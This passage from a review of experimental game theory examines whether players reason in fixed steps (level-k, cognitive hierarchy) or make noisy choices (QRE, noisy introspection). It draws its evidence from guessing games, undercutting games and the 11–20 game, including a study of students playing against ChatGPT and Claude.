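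Studies that test whether players reason in steps at all find a much lower strategic share. Hahn and colleagues fitted a model that allows for players who do not follow the theory, and estimated that about 25% of their players were compatible with step-k thinking. *A two-step guessing game* (Li and Rong, 2024) uses a game designed to separate choices based on best-response reasoning from choices that happen to give the same numbers. It found that 81% of subjects did not follow such reasoning, whereas the usual interpretation of guesses would have given 12%. These results are hard to compare with the newspaper shares because the subjects and designs differ, but both suggest treating a mixture's level-1 and level-2 shares as upper limits on how many people reasoned that way, at least when its densities are wide.

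## Whether individual players keep to one level

A mixture model estimates what share of players is at each level, but not whether the same players would be at that level in another game. If a fifth of the players guess like level-2 players when p is 2/3, and a fifth do so when p is 1/2, these may be the same people or different ones. A player's level is a trait, and their guess in one game helps predict their guess in the next, only if the two groups are mostly the same people.

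Researchers collect several guesses from each player. They withhold the results until the end, because players who saw the average after each game would react to it.

### What a second guess adds

The kinds of player who might guess 22 when p is 2/3 would part ways in other games.

| How the player reached 22 | p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from 50 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
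| One step from 33.3 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 30 |
| Three steps from 75 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| Always picks a favourite number | 22 | 22 | 22 |

A second guess with p = 1/2 helps only a little in identifying a player's level, because the four predictions are still close together and people rarely hit a prediction exactly. A guess with p = 0.9 separates the predictions much better.

Several guesses together can strongly favor one rule over another even when each guess is weak evidence. If each guess is only twice as likely under one rule as under another, the odds in favor of the first rule are 64 to 1 after six guesses and more than 65,000 to 1 after 16. This calculation assumes that the player used the same rule every time, so it isn't evidence that people do.

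### Six values of p for each player

Hahn and colleagues recruited 106 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each played six guessing games, with p equal to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The players entered all six guesses on one screen, which plotted them against p, and they could adjust their guesses until they submitted. Everyone got 25 cents, and the winner of each game got $50.

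The researchers looked for features that every step-k strategy must share, without assuming a starting point of 50 or any particular beliefs about other players. Under every such strategy, the guess is a sum of positive multiples of p, p², p³ and so on. It must therefore be 0 when p is 0, rise with p, and be convex in p, meaning that its slope never decreases as p grows.

| Strategy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
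|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Level 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 18 | 24.5 | 50 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 2, τ = 1.5 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Adds 5 each time | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

The player in the last row matches a level-1 player until the final game. Several people in the experiment did something similar. Many copied the numbers that the instruction video used as examples for p = 0.3 and p = 0.4, and some seem to have carried on by adding the same amount each time. The last gap in p, from 0.7 to 1, is three times as wide as the others, so their curves flatten there and break the rule. Without the game at p = 1, a researcher would have counted them as step-k players.

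To allow for error, Hahn and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, to each player's guesses. Three points determine the curve: its height at p = 0, its height at p = 1 and one point in between. The curve is convex if the middle point lies below the straight line joining the other two. Guesses scatter around the curve, more widely for some players than others. The model is Bayesian, so it updates prior probabilities with the data. It also estimates all the players together, which pulls extreme individual curves towards the rest of the group.

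The step-k shape had an average prior probability of 56%. With the data included, the estimated share of players with this shape was 26%, with a 95% probability that the share was below 35%. About 87% of players had a curve through 0, but only 30% of those curves were convex. Individually, 23 of the 106 players were more likely than not to have the step-k shape. Hahn and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Coricelli and Nagel, who classified 7 of 20 participants as taking more than one step.

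The players who failed the test generally chose higher numbers as p rose, and many followed an orderly pattern, so they were not guessing at random. But best responses to beliefs about lower levels could not produce that pattern, whatever those beliefs were.

The 25% figure is less exact than it sounds, for two reasons. First, nobody in the main experiment played with p = 0, so the model extrapolated each curve down from p = 0.3. In a pilot round with p = 0, some people chose positive numbers. Second, level-1 players guess 50p, which is a straight line and so lies exactly on the border between the shapes that pass and those that fail. A small error in either direction therefore decides the result. Nearly a quarter of the players had a probability between 40% and 60% of passing. Hahn and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper limit on step-k thinking, which is reasonable for players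 who take two or more steps but doubtful for those who take one.

### Sixteen two-player games

In the 16 two-player games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, each level's predictions are much more distinctive. Each player has an interval and a multiplier, and aims for the opponent's guess times that multiplier. A perfect guess earns 300 points. A player loses 1.1 points for each unit of error up to 200, and 0.1 points for each unit from there to 1,000.

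*On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) reuses some of these games. In one of them, you choose from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 0.7, and your opponent chooses from 300 to 900 with a multiplier of 1.3. A level-1 player expects the middle of the opponent's interval, 600, and guesses 420. A level-2 player expects the opponent to be level 1 and guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, and so guesses 273. Level 3 guesses 382, and the equilibrium guess is 210. The guesses don't fall steadily as the level rises, so someone who simply likes low numbers won't look like a high-level player.

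Exact matches are therefore strong evidence that a player is following a rule. Georganas and colleagues calculate that someone choosing at random would match one of the four predictions 0.7% of the time. At that rate, the chance of seven matches in 16 games is about one in a hundred billion. Yet 43 of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 88 students matched a single rule, usually a level-k rule, in at least seven games, so they were plainly following it.

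The evidence about the remaining students is much weaker. According to Hahn and colleagues, Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of the 88 students unclassified. Even the students who matched a rule in seven games could have departed from it in the other nine.

*Application*, a tutorial chapter on fitting level-k models, re-estimates these data with Bayesian methods. A histogram of the guesses' last digits shows that the students mostly chose multiples of ten, so the chapter divides all guesses and limits by ten and rounds them. An interval from 100 to 500 then has 41 possible guesses instead of 401, which makes an exact match on the rounded scale more likely by chance.

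For each player and each level from 1 to 5, the model assumes that the player makes exactly the level's best choice with some probability, ρ. Otherwise the player makes a noisy choice, in which guesses with higher expected payoffs are more likely. The probability that a player is at level k is then proportional to

prior probability of k × P(guess 1 | k) × P(guess 2 | k) × … × P(guess 16 | k),

and each level starts at 20%. The result is a set of five probabilities for each player instead of a single label. If a player's guesses fit levels 1 and 2 equally well, the average level is 1.5, which reflects uncertainty about the player and not one and a half steps of reasoning.

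This method has no level for people who follow no rule, so everyone gets an average level between 1 and 5. A low ρ shows that a player rarely made the exact choice. The formula multiplies across all 16 games, so it assumes that each player's level is constant.

### Whether a level carries over to other games

Georganas and colleagues tested whether players keep to one level by estimating a separate level for every player in every game. Their subjects, 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University, played six two-player guessing games and four new "undercutting" games without feedback.

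In the first undercutting game, both players choose a whole number from 1 to 7. You win $10 from your opponent if they choose 4 or less and your number is exactly one lower, or if you choose 4 and they choose something higher. A single choice is enough to identify a level, because level 1 chooses 4, the best choice against a random opponent, level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2, and higher levels choose the equilibrium, 1.

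Players were fairly consistent across the four undercutting games, where 39% had the same level every time and 63% had it at least three times. In the six guessing games, only 6% had the same level throughout. Another measure compares how often a player has the same level in two randomly chosen games with how often this would happen if levels were random draws.

| | Same level in two games | Expected from random levels | Reversals per pair that kept its order |
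|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| Undercutting against guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games | 41.9% | 32.3% | 0.55 |

The last column is for testing a weaker claim, that levels vary between games but some people always think further than others. It compares pairs of players who were at different levels in both games. The figure would be 1 if levels were random and close to 0 if the ranking were perfectly stable. The ranking was stable in the undercutting games and close to random in the guessing games. A player who ranked above another in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to rank below that player than above them in the guessing games.

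The mix of levels also varied widely between guessing games. The share of level-0 players ranged from 0.9% to 43.1%. In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, the share of level-1 players was 22% in one game and 74% in another. If everybody kept to one level, these shares would be roughly constant.

Some of the instability comes from the method. With only one guess per estimate, a noisy guess can put a player at the wrong level. Georganas and colleagues also show that their statistical model is biased toward level 1. Level-1 players expect the opponent to be anywhere in the interval, so large errors reduce their expected payoff only slightly, and the model therefore treats large errors as consistent with level 1. It would classify many players as level 1 even if they guessed at random. To reduce the noise, the researchers estimated levels from groups of games. With eight games per estimate, Costa-Gomes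 and Crawford's players were nearly as stable as players in the undercutting games. Grouping did not help with the Ohio State players, so noise in single guesses probably doesn't explain their inconsistency.

Training is a more likely reason for the gap between the two experiments. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's students read 19 screens of instructions and could take part only if they passed a four-question test, which asked them to work out their best response to a given guess and their opponent's best response to a guess of their own. The Ohio State students had five printed pages and no test. Of their guesses, 14% matched a level or equilibrium exactly, compared with 19% in the earlier data.

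Georganas and colleagues conclude that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, which people use in some games and under some instructions but not others. Crawford and colleagues defend the test by arguing that people outside the laboratory usually understand their payoffs. That is a fair reason to make sure subjects know the rules, but asking them to calculate the opponent's best response to their own guess comes close to teaching the second step. The 43 students who matched a rule show that trained people can follow one consistently, but they are weaker evidence of how untrained people play.

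Both families of games differ from the ordinary guessing game, where the interval is always 0 to 100 and only p changes. Players might find it easier to keep to one rule in the ordinary game, but most of Hahn's players, who played it, did not produce the curve that a fixed number of steps requires.

### Changing the opponent

Levels could also vary because people expect different things from different opponents. A person who guesses 33 against classmates and 22 against professors can evidently take two steps, so the guess of 33 reflects a belief about classmates. In a 2012 experiment, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues found that people chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates.

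Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, ran a similar comparison with language models as opponents. In April 2024, 72 students played a three-player game with p = 2/3 and a prize of £3, once against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by an average of 18, and just over a third guessed higher, by an average of 7. The share who chose 0 was 4% against people and 15% against the chatbots.

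The same people made both guesses, so a difference in ability between groups can't explain the change. Practice might explain it, because the game against the chatbots always came later. In one session, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the gap between the averages shrinks to 4 and is no longer statistically significant, although more people still chose 0 against the chatbots than against people.

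Eleven students chose 0 against the chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Six said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone shared the prize. Both models had chosen 50, and any lower guess beats two guesses of 50, so these students won despite being wrong about their opponents. Both models are now long out of date, and people may expect something different from current ones.

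Georganas and colleagues also varied the opponent. Their students took five short tests of reasoning, memory and social perception, then played every game against a random participant, the person with the highest total test score and the person with the lowest. In the undercutting games, estimated levels were higher against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer, with more equilibrium choices and fewer at levels 1 and 2. In the guessing games, the opponent made no measurable difference. Players who chose the equilibrium in the undercutting games were the least likely to adjust, so some of them may play it whoever they face.

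### The costs and gains of thinking

An unchanged guess is harder to interpret than a changed one. Players may think all opponents are alike, or may already be reasoning as many steps ahead as they can. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, separate these possibilities with a model in which players act as if they weigh the effort of each further step against its value.

The effort each step of reasoning takes depends on the player's ability and the type of game, and the step's value depends on the payoffs. Players compare the two one step at a time and stop before the first step that takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose the first four steps take a player 1, 3, 6 and 10 units of effort, and each step is worth 5 of the same units. The player stops after two steps. If higher stakes raise the value of each step to 8, the player takes three.

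This limit is the most that the player can work out, but the player may act on fewer steps. If the player's limit is L and he or she believes that the opponent stops after M steps, then

steps acted on = 1 + the smaller of L − 1 and M.

A player who can take at most three steps uses two against an opponent expected to take one, and all three against an opponent expected to take five. In this model, players can therefore believe that an opponent thinks further than they do, which the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models rule out.

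A player who notices after a few steps that the same calculation keeps repeating can go all the way to the equilibrium with almost no extra effort. That would fit the newspaper contests, where few readers described stopping at level 3 and many worked out the equilibrium.

Alaoui and Penta tested the model with 120 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game. Two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who chooses exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens. If the numbers are equal, both players get 10 extra. A player who ignores the opponent picks 20, so one step leads to 19, two steps to 18, and so on down to the equilibrium of 11. Alaoui and Penta preferred this game to the ordinary guessing game because it has an obvious starting point and the best response is easy to calculate.

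Half of the students were labelled "maths and sciences" or "humanities". The others took a test with logic puzzles and were labelled "high" or "low". Each student played in three situations: against someone with the same label, against someone with the other label, and against the number that someone with the other label had chosen when playing against someone in their own group. The last situation tests beliefs about beliefs, since a maths student might expect a humanities student to think harder when facing a maths student than when facing another humanities student. The students also played all three situations with a bonus of 80 tokens instead of 20.

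| Average choice | Same label | Other label | Other label, playing among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths or high, bonus 20 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Maths or high, bonus 80 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low, bonus 20 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Humanities or low, bonus 80 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

With the small bonus, maths and high-scoring students chose higher numbers against opponents from the other group, and so acted on fewer steps. The difference is at most 0.7 of a step. It is clearly significant only between the first and last columns, and is not significant between the middle and last. These students could take more steps than they used against the other group, so their beliefs about their opponents determined their choices. The humanities and low-scoring students chose about the same number against everyone. The model can explain this if they were already at their own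 limit, or if they saw little difference between the groups.

The larger bonus had a stronger effect, lowering the average choice by between 0.5 and 1.4 in all six comparisons, and every difference was significant. Alaoui and Penta take this as evidence that people think further when doing so pays more. The higher estimate of τ that Camerer and colleagues found with larger prizes is consistent with this but comes from few people.

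But a larger bonus can lower choices without any extra thinking. Suppose a player believes that 45% of opponents choose 19 and 55% choose 18. With a bonus of 20, choosing 18 earns 32.5 tokens on average and choosing 17 earns 28. With a bonus of 80, 18 earns 59.5 and 17 earns 61. The player should switch from 18 to 17, although their reasoning and beliefs have not changed. This cannot happen to a level-k player, who expects everyone to choose the same number, but it can happen to players with more mixed beliefs, including those in the cognitive hierarchy model. The experiment shows that stakes change choices, but it is less conclusive about whether they change the depth of reasoning.

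Surprisingly, the humanities and low-scoring students chose lower numbers than the others in every column of the table, which would normally count as deeper reasoning. Noise may partly explain this. Somebody who picks at random from 11 to 20 averages 15.5, almost exactly this group's average with the large bonus. Random choice can't fully explain the result, because the group's most common choices were still 18 and 17. But an average number of steps can rise because people think further or because they choose more erratically.

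### Ability when beliefs do not matter

To measure ability separately from doubts about other people, Barak and Costa-Gomes included a task in which students saw their opponents' numbers before choosing. In a nine-player game of this kind, 59 of the 72 students gave the best answer. Yet only 16 chose 0 in at least one of two two-player guessing games, where 0 always wins or ties. Most students could therefore do the arithmetic once they knew what the others would choose, but did not see that the opponent's number does not matter in a two-player game.

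Barak and Costa-Gomes identified 12 students with high strategic ability, using the two-player games and two checks on whether students responded sensibly to known and expected guesses. These students seemed more likely than the rest to choose 0 against the chatbots. This evidence is weak because the statistical test includes 17 such students instead of 12, and the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

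Grosskopf and Nagel moved people between two-player games and large groups. After ten rounds in fixed pairs, with full information about the opponent's choices, 25 of 34 students chose 0. When they then joined a large group, most raised their numbers. A player would also do this if they understood why 0 wins with two players but expected others in a large group to choose higher numbers.

Another 36 students played in the opposite order, and they also raised their numbers when they moved from the large group to the pairs. Doubts about others can't explain this change. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that most positive guesses in large groups come from limited reasoning, not from clever players' doubts about others. This conclusion fits the beginners they tested better than the newspaper readers, because many of those readers had worked out the equilibrium.

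### Scores on cognitive tests

Hahn and colleagues gave their players a puzzle whose obvious answer is wrong. A bat and a ball cost $30.10 together, and the bat costs $25 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost $5.10 but costs $2.55. The 34% who answered correctly were estimated to be 20 percentage points more likely than the others to use a step-k strategy. Each extra minute spent on the games was associated with a further 4-point increase, while sex, age and education made no significant difference. The extra minutes may reflect interest in the task as much as ability.

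Georganas and colleagues describe an experiment by Burnham and colleagues, who gave people a 20-minute test of cognitive ability and then a guessing game. High scorers guessed much closer to the equilibrium, and low scorers averaged close to 50. Random guesses would also average about 50, so the low scorers may not have been reasoning about other players.

In these results, ability is more strongly linked with whether people reason in steps than with how many steps they take. In the Ohio State experiment, scores for general intelligence, memory and a bidding problem did not predict a player's level in either family of games. In the undercutting games, players at levels 0 and 1 did worse on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, which might mean they pay less attention to what other people are thinking. Georganas and colleagues ran many such comparisons, so one or two significant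 results could be due to chance.

Scores on the puzzles with a tempting wrong answer predicted earnings better. Students who solved more of these puzzles earned more in the games, with earnings calculated by matching each choice against those of all the other participants. In the guessing games, level-2 players had the highest puzzle scores, above level-3 and equilibrium players. Most opponents behaved roughly like level-1 players, so level 2 was the most profitable level. A clever player who judged the others correctly would therefore choose level 2, while a player who took more steps would earn less despite looking more sophisticated.

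## Noisy choice as a rival explanation

The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models allow players to have wrong beliefs about one another but assume that they best respond to those beliefs. Players above level 0 estimate the average and multiply it by p, and both models treat the result as a best response. *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests* (Breitmoser, 2012) shows that this guess is generally not a best response, even with three or more players.

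### Many guesses win

Suppose p is 2/3 and a player expects 14 others to choose 50. If the player guesses x, the average is (700 + x)/15 and the target is two-thirds of that. A guess of 14 gives a target of 31.7, which is 17.7 away from 14 and 18.3 away from 50, so the player wins. Any guess between about 13.4 and 50 wins the whole prize, and because the prize doesn't grow with accuracy, the level-1 guess of 33.3 is no better than any other guess in that range.

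Level 2 allows an even wider range of guesses, because a level-2 player expects the others to be at level 1, and level-1 players can choose many different numbers. If the others all choose 49, any guess from about 13.1 to 49 wins. If they all choose 14, the winning range is about 3.8 to 14. A level-2 guess could therefore be almost anywhere between 3.6 and 50. With p = 1/2, even 0 wins against 14 players who choose 50, so someone who took a single step of reasoning could make the equilibrium guess.

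Breitmoser concludes that strict iterated best response doesn't produce a sequence close to 50p, 50p² and so on. In a 2010 working paper, Breitmoser had found that the sequence remains ambiguous when players guard against small mistakes by others. Modelling the reasoning exactly also made the fit considerably worse and left equilibrium types as the dominant group.

Defenders of the rule can answer that the example depends on the player being certain what the others will do. A player who is unsure has a reason to stay near the expected target. The simplest case is a three-player game with p = 2/3 in which the other two players choose at random between 0 and 100.

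| Guess | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 25.8 | 72% |
| 33.3 | 67% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 50 | 36% |

Uncertainty removes the long range of equally good guesses, but the best guess is 25.8. This is below both 33.3, which is p times the expected average, and 28.6, which would hit the target if the others averaged 50. Breitmoser is right about the best response, though choosing 33.3 lowers a player's chance of winning by less than five percentage points. Multiplying the expected average by p is still a decent rule of thumb, but it no longer follows from the assumption that players maximise their chance of winning. The level-k model was supposed to add that justification to the step-k rule.

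### Better choices more often

If a range of guesses does almost equally well, it seems odd to predict that everybody will pick the very best. A logit response replaces the single best choice with probabilities that rise with expected payoff. If U(x) is the expected payoff of x, given the player's beliefs, the player chooses x with probability

P(x) = exp(λU(x)) / [the sum of exp(λU(y)) over all choices y].

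The precision parameter, λ, measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. Some researchers use the noise parameter μ = 1/λ instead, where a high μ means noisy choice.

In the three-player game, with the prize as the unit of payoff and λ = 10, a guess near 26 is about 34 times as likely as a guess near 50, but only about one and a half times as likely as a guess near 33. About two-thirds of the guesses fall between 18 and 34. A single noisy response to random opponents therefore covers most of the range that Nagel's neighbourhoods divide between one and two steps.

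Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), developed by the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, drops the random opponents as well. It has no levels, and all players make logit responses and correctly expect the resulting scatter of guesses. When λ is 0 the average guess is 50, and as λ rises the equilibrium moves towards everyone choosing 0, so some intermediate λ gives an average of 30.

Players with correct beliefs could average 30 even when they know that the target is 20, because there is much more room for error above 20 than below it. Players who aim low and miss will therefore pull the average up. This would also produce a few high guesses and a median below the mean, as in all three of Nagel's sessions with p = 1/2.

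### Noise that grows with each step

The assumption that players have correct beliefs is hard to justify when people play for the first time. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's model of noisy introspection keeps the logit response but drops that assumption. A player thinks about what the others will do, what the others think the player will do, and so on, and each further layer of thought is at least as noisy as the one before. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, compare this to planning ahead in chess, where positions get harder to picture the further ahead they are.

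Suppose the noise in the player's own choice is 0.05 of the prize and quadruples at each further layer of reasoning, to 0.2, 0.8 and 3.2. In the three-player game, a fourth-layer response to random opponents is then almost random itself, because the best guess is only 1.25 times as likely as one that cannot win. Adding a fifth layer would change almost nothing. The effect of further reasoning therefore shrinks gradually instead of stopping at a fixed k, and the guess falls between the response to random play and the equilibrium. It stays in the 20s if noise rises quickly from layer to layer and goes lower if noise rises slowly.

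If the noise is the same in every layer and the process converges, the result is QRE. With no noise in the first k layers and infinite noise after that, the result is the level-k model with random level-0 players. Goeree and colleagues use a version between the two, which they call NI-k, with the same moderate noise in the first k layers and random play beyond them. A level-2 player in NI-k makes a noisy response to a noisy response to random play. Unlike a player in the usual level-k model with errors added, this player takes the others' errors into account.

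### Breitmoser's comparison

Breitmoser argues that QRE and noisy introspection can account for the choices and beliefs of players usually placed at levels 2 to 4. Breitmoser fitted mixtures of these two models to six guessing-game data sets, and the mixtures described the choices better than mixtures of level-k types did. In the 2010 working paper, a logit model in which players choose their own level also fitted standard data sets better than three variants of the level-k model.

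If so, the estimated share of "level-2 players" depends on the model as much as on the people. The same guess of 22 counts as two steps in one mixture and as a noisy equilibrium choice in another. The 2010 paper says that levels of reasoning cannot be measured independently of the underlying model. Consistent with this, the normal and beta mixtures often gave the same small group quite different shares.

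A noisy-choice model can fit better overall without explaining every feature of the guesses. The newspaper readers' guesses have sharp peaks at 33 and 22, which logit response is bad at producing because neighbouring numbers have almost the same chance of winning. Under logit response in the three-player example, 33 should be slightly less common than 32. People who write exactly 33 or 33.3 have almost certainly multiplied 50 by two-thirds. The interval test in Nagel's data is less decisive, because it counts any guess from 30 to 37 as one step.

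The two-player game is a problem for both accounts. The level-k model rules out guesses above 0 for everyone above level 0, while noisy choice allows them. But a guess of x beats a random opponent with probability (100 − x)%, so each step up from 0 lowers the chance of winning. With λ = 10, players who respond to random opponents should average about 10 in the two-player game and 26 in the three-player game. The Caltech students' averages in the two games were almost the same, and a model in which errors depend on payoffs can't explain that.

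### The 11–20 game

In the guessing game, step-by-step reasoning and noisy choice both predict low guesses that rise and fall with p. The 11–20 game separates the two explanations better, because an experimenter can change the cost of a step without changing the steps. In *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein ran the original version with 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University. As in Alaoui and Penta's later version, players received the amount they requested, in this case in shekels, plus 20 more if they asked for exactly one less than their opponent. A tie paid no bonus, but each step down from 20 still lowered the request by one.

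| Request | Equilibrium | Students | Expected payoff against these students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 20 |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 23 |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 11–14 | 0% | 13% | 14.2 or less |

Almost three-quarters of the students chose 19, 18 or 17, which correspond to one, two and three steps of reasoning. Arad and Rubinstein then asked the students, without prior warning, to explain their choices in writing. Nearly everyone who chose 18 or 19 described the matching number of steps, and so did 77% of those who chose 17. Nobody who chose a number from 12 to 15 described five or more steps, and many called their choice a guess.

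Goeree and colleagues point out that QRE could also explain these choices, because 17, 18 and 19 all paid more than the safe 20. But 16 paid more than 18 or 19, and in a QRE people must choose better-paying requests more often. Five times as many students chose 18 as chose 16. Unlike noise around correct beliefs, a limit of about three steps of reasoning explains that gap.

Another version of the game, with 72 students, also favours step reasoning over noisy choice. In this version, a player who asked for 20 won the bonus if the opponent asked for 11. Hardly anyone asks for 11, so the change adds less than one shekel to the expected value of asking for 20. Yet the share choosing 19 rose from 12% to 47%, and the share choosing 17 fell from 32% to 10%. Arad and Rubinstein argue that the change made 20 easier to justify, so more players expected their opponent to choose it and stopped one step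 below.

### Moving the numbers

Goeree and colleagues put the ten numbers in a row of boxes and gave the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the opponent's. In the standard order, 11 to 20 from left to right, the game is the same as before. In their "extreme" order, the boxes run 19, 18 and so on down to 11, with 20 still at the far right. If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 should now choose 11, level 2 should choose 12, and level 9 should choose 19.

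The experiment used both orders, and one in between, with 72 students in Zurich. In the standard order, 77% of choices were 17, 18 or 19, much as in Tel Aviv. In the extreme order, choices were concentrated on 19 and 20. In a level-k model, choosing 19 in that order takes nine steps of reasoning, which is implausible for these students. Asking for 19 gives up one point for a chance at 20 more, whereas asking for 11 gives up nine points and beats asking for 20 only if the opponent chooses 20 more than 45% of the time. A player who expects others' choices to be spread across the boxes has good reason to prefer 19.

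QRE captures this with no new assumptions. From the standard order, Goeree and colleagues estimated a noise parameter of about 3.1 points. Solving for the equilibrium with the same noise in both orders gives these predictions:

| Request | Standard order | Extreme order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 17% |
| 19 | 20% | 37% |
| 18 | 23% | 17% |
| 17 | 21% | 10% |
| 16 | 13% | 6% |
| 11–15 | 11% | 13% |

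The peak moves from 18 to 19 because the cost of each box has changed. The prediction for 20 is too low, as 20 made up 27% of actual choices in the extreme order.

Goeree and colleagues fitted each model to the standard order and used it to predict choices in five other games. Two were the reordered versions, and three used the numbers 1 to 10 with a different group of 72 students. A score of 0% means the predictions were no better than random, and 100% means they matched the actual frequencies exactly. All the models in this table allow for errors, which become rarer as the payoff they lose gets larger.

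| Model | Log-likelihood, standard order | Score for choices | Score for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −431.9 | 62.7% | 44.3% |
| QRE | −386.3 | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Level-k, level 0 chooses 20 | −373.6 | 60.1% | −5.0% |
| Level-k, level 0 random | −372.7 | 48.5% | −0.9% |
| Noisy introspection (NI-k) | −360.1 | 81.3% | 63.7% |

Both level-k models fitted the standard order better than QRE did but predicted the other games much worse, so a researcher who compared them on the standard game alone would have picked the worse predictor. The scores rest on the assumption that each person stays at one level throughout, which earlier evidence makes doubtful. Without that assumption, the score of the level-k model with a random level 0 rises to 69.3%, still below those of both models in which players expect noise.

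The belief scores come from asking students how many of the other 23 people in the session would choose each box. None of the students playing with 11 to 20 put everybody in one box, and 87% of their answers spread the others over three to seven boxes. This is strong evidence against a belief that all others are exactly one level lower. It is less clear evidence that people expect noise, because a cognitive hierarchy player would also spread the others over several boxes. Goeree and colleagues left that model out, saying it performs much like the models they tested.

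Level-k beliefs were also rare in other games. Across thirteen games, *S Equilibrium* (2023) reports that 3.7% of stated beliefs were level-k beliefs and that 63.8% of choices were best replies to the player's own stated belief. Another 25.6% were second-best replies, which is roughly the pattern logit response predicts. A low share of level-k beliefs was likely because they are very specific, but 3.7% is still very low for a model meant to describe what players believe.

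QRE and noisy introspection predicted about equally well overall, but noisy introspection came closer to predicting how consistently people chose. Each student played each game three times without feedback, and made the same choice all three times in 26.9% of cases. QRE predicted 6.4%, because it treats everyone as the same noisy player, and noisy introspection predicted 16.5%. People therefore differ from one another in a lasting way, which is the part of the level-k idea that Goeree and colleagues keep.

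### Levels with noise

Choo and Kaplan (2014), in *Explaining Behavior in the "11-20" Game*, changed the game in a different way and reached a more favourable view of levels. They allowed requests in steps of 0.5 or 0.25 and paid the bonus for undercutting the opponent by any amount up to 1. If level 0 asks for 20 and everyone else takes exact steps, the share of students at each level should not depend on the step size, but it did. Levels 1 to 3 made up 73% of students with whole numbers and 41% with steps of 0.5. In another year's class, they made up 40% with steps of 0.5 and 7% with steps of 0.25. In that last game, a quarter of the students asked for 19, nominally level 4, which wins the bonus against any request from 19.25 to 20.

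When Choo and Kaplan let players above level 0 make logit responses, both the level-k and the cognitive hierarchy model fitted better than QRE in all four sessions. The level-k version has seven parameters and QRE has one, and after the Akaike penalty for extra parameters, the two are practically tied in two of the sessions. The cognitive hierarchy version has only two parameters and still does better than QRE in all four.

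This conflicts with Goeree and colleagues less than it appears to, because players in Choo and Kaplan's version respond to the noisy choices of the level below. That makes it noisy introspection with level 0 fixed at 20. The two studies agree that exact steps fail and that players must expect errors, but disagree about whether QRE, which has no levels, performs as well. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) also combines levels with noisy choice. Players in its guessing game aim for two-thirds of a weighted average of lower-level guesses, the target Breitmoser objects to, but can miss it.

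### The 2026 replication

In their August 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues also repeat the extreme order with the 72 Virginia students from their guessing game, who again sent messages to their team-mates. Choices again clustered on 19 and 20, with 47 of the 72 students suggesting one or the other. The messages show what the students were thinking, which the Zurich experiment could not do.

Some of the 19s may have a simpler source. The research assistants classed 31 students as level 0, far more than the 11 in the guessing game. Only 12 of the 31 asked for 20, while eight asked for 19 and the rest for amounts from 12 to 18. If level-1 players respond to these choices, their best choice is 19, because only 39% of level-0 players are at 20 and choosing 11 to undercut them earns less. Level 2 would then choose 20, since no box lies to the left of 19. The 19s and 20s could therefore come from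 ordinary level-0, level-1 and level-2 players.

That account requires strategic players to know how level-0 players behave, but the messages suggest they don't. The 21 students who stated a belief about level-0 play put an average of 70% of the weight on 20. Against that average belief, asking for 11 earns 25 points and asking for 19 earns about 21, so a level-1 player who held it would still choose 11. Wang and colleagues claim only that the beliefs make low-level explanations of 19 and 20 possible, depending on where a player starts, and they offer this as a complement to noisy introspection. A random level 0 also makes 19 the level-1 choice in the extreme order, but Goeree and colleagues had included that version among the models that predicted poorly.

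Many of the students seem to have had a simpler motive, since 34 of the 47 who suggested 19 or 20 mentioned securing a safe payoff. When undercutting 20 means giving up nine points, taking the safe payoff is sensible, and a student who does so may still be able to take a step in a game where it means giving up less. In the standard order, where a step means giving up one point, only 13 of the same students were at level 0. But they always played that version last, so practice may explain part of the drop.

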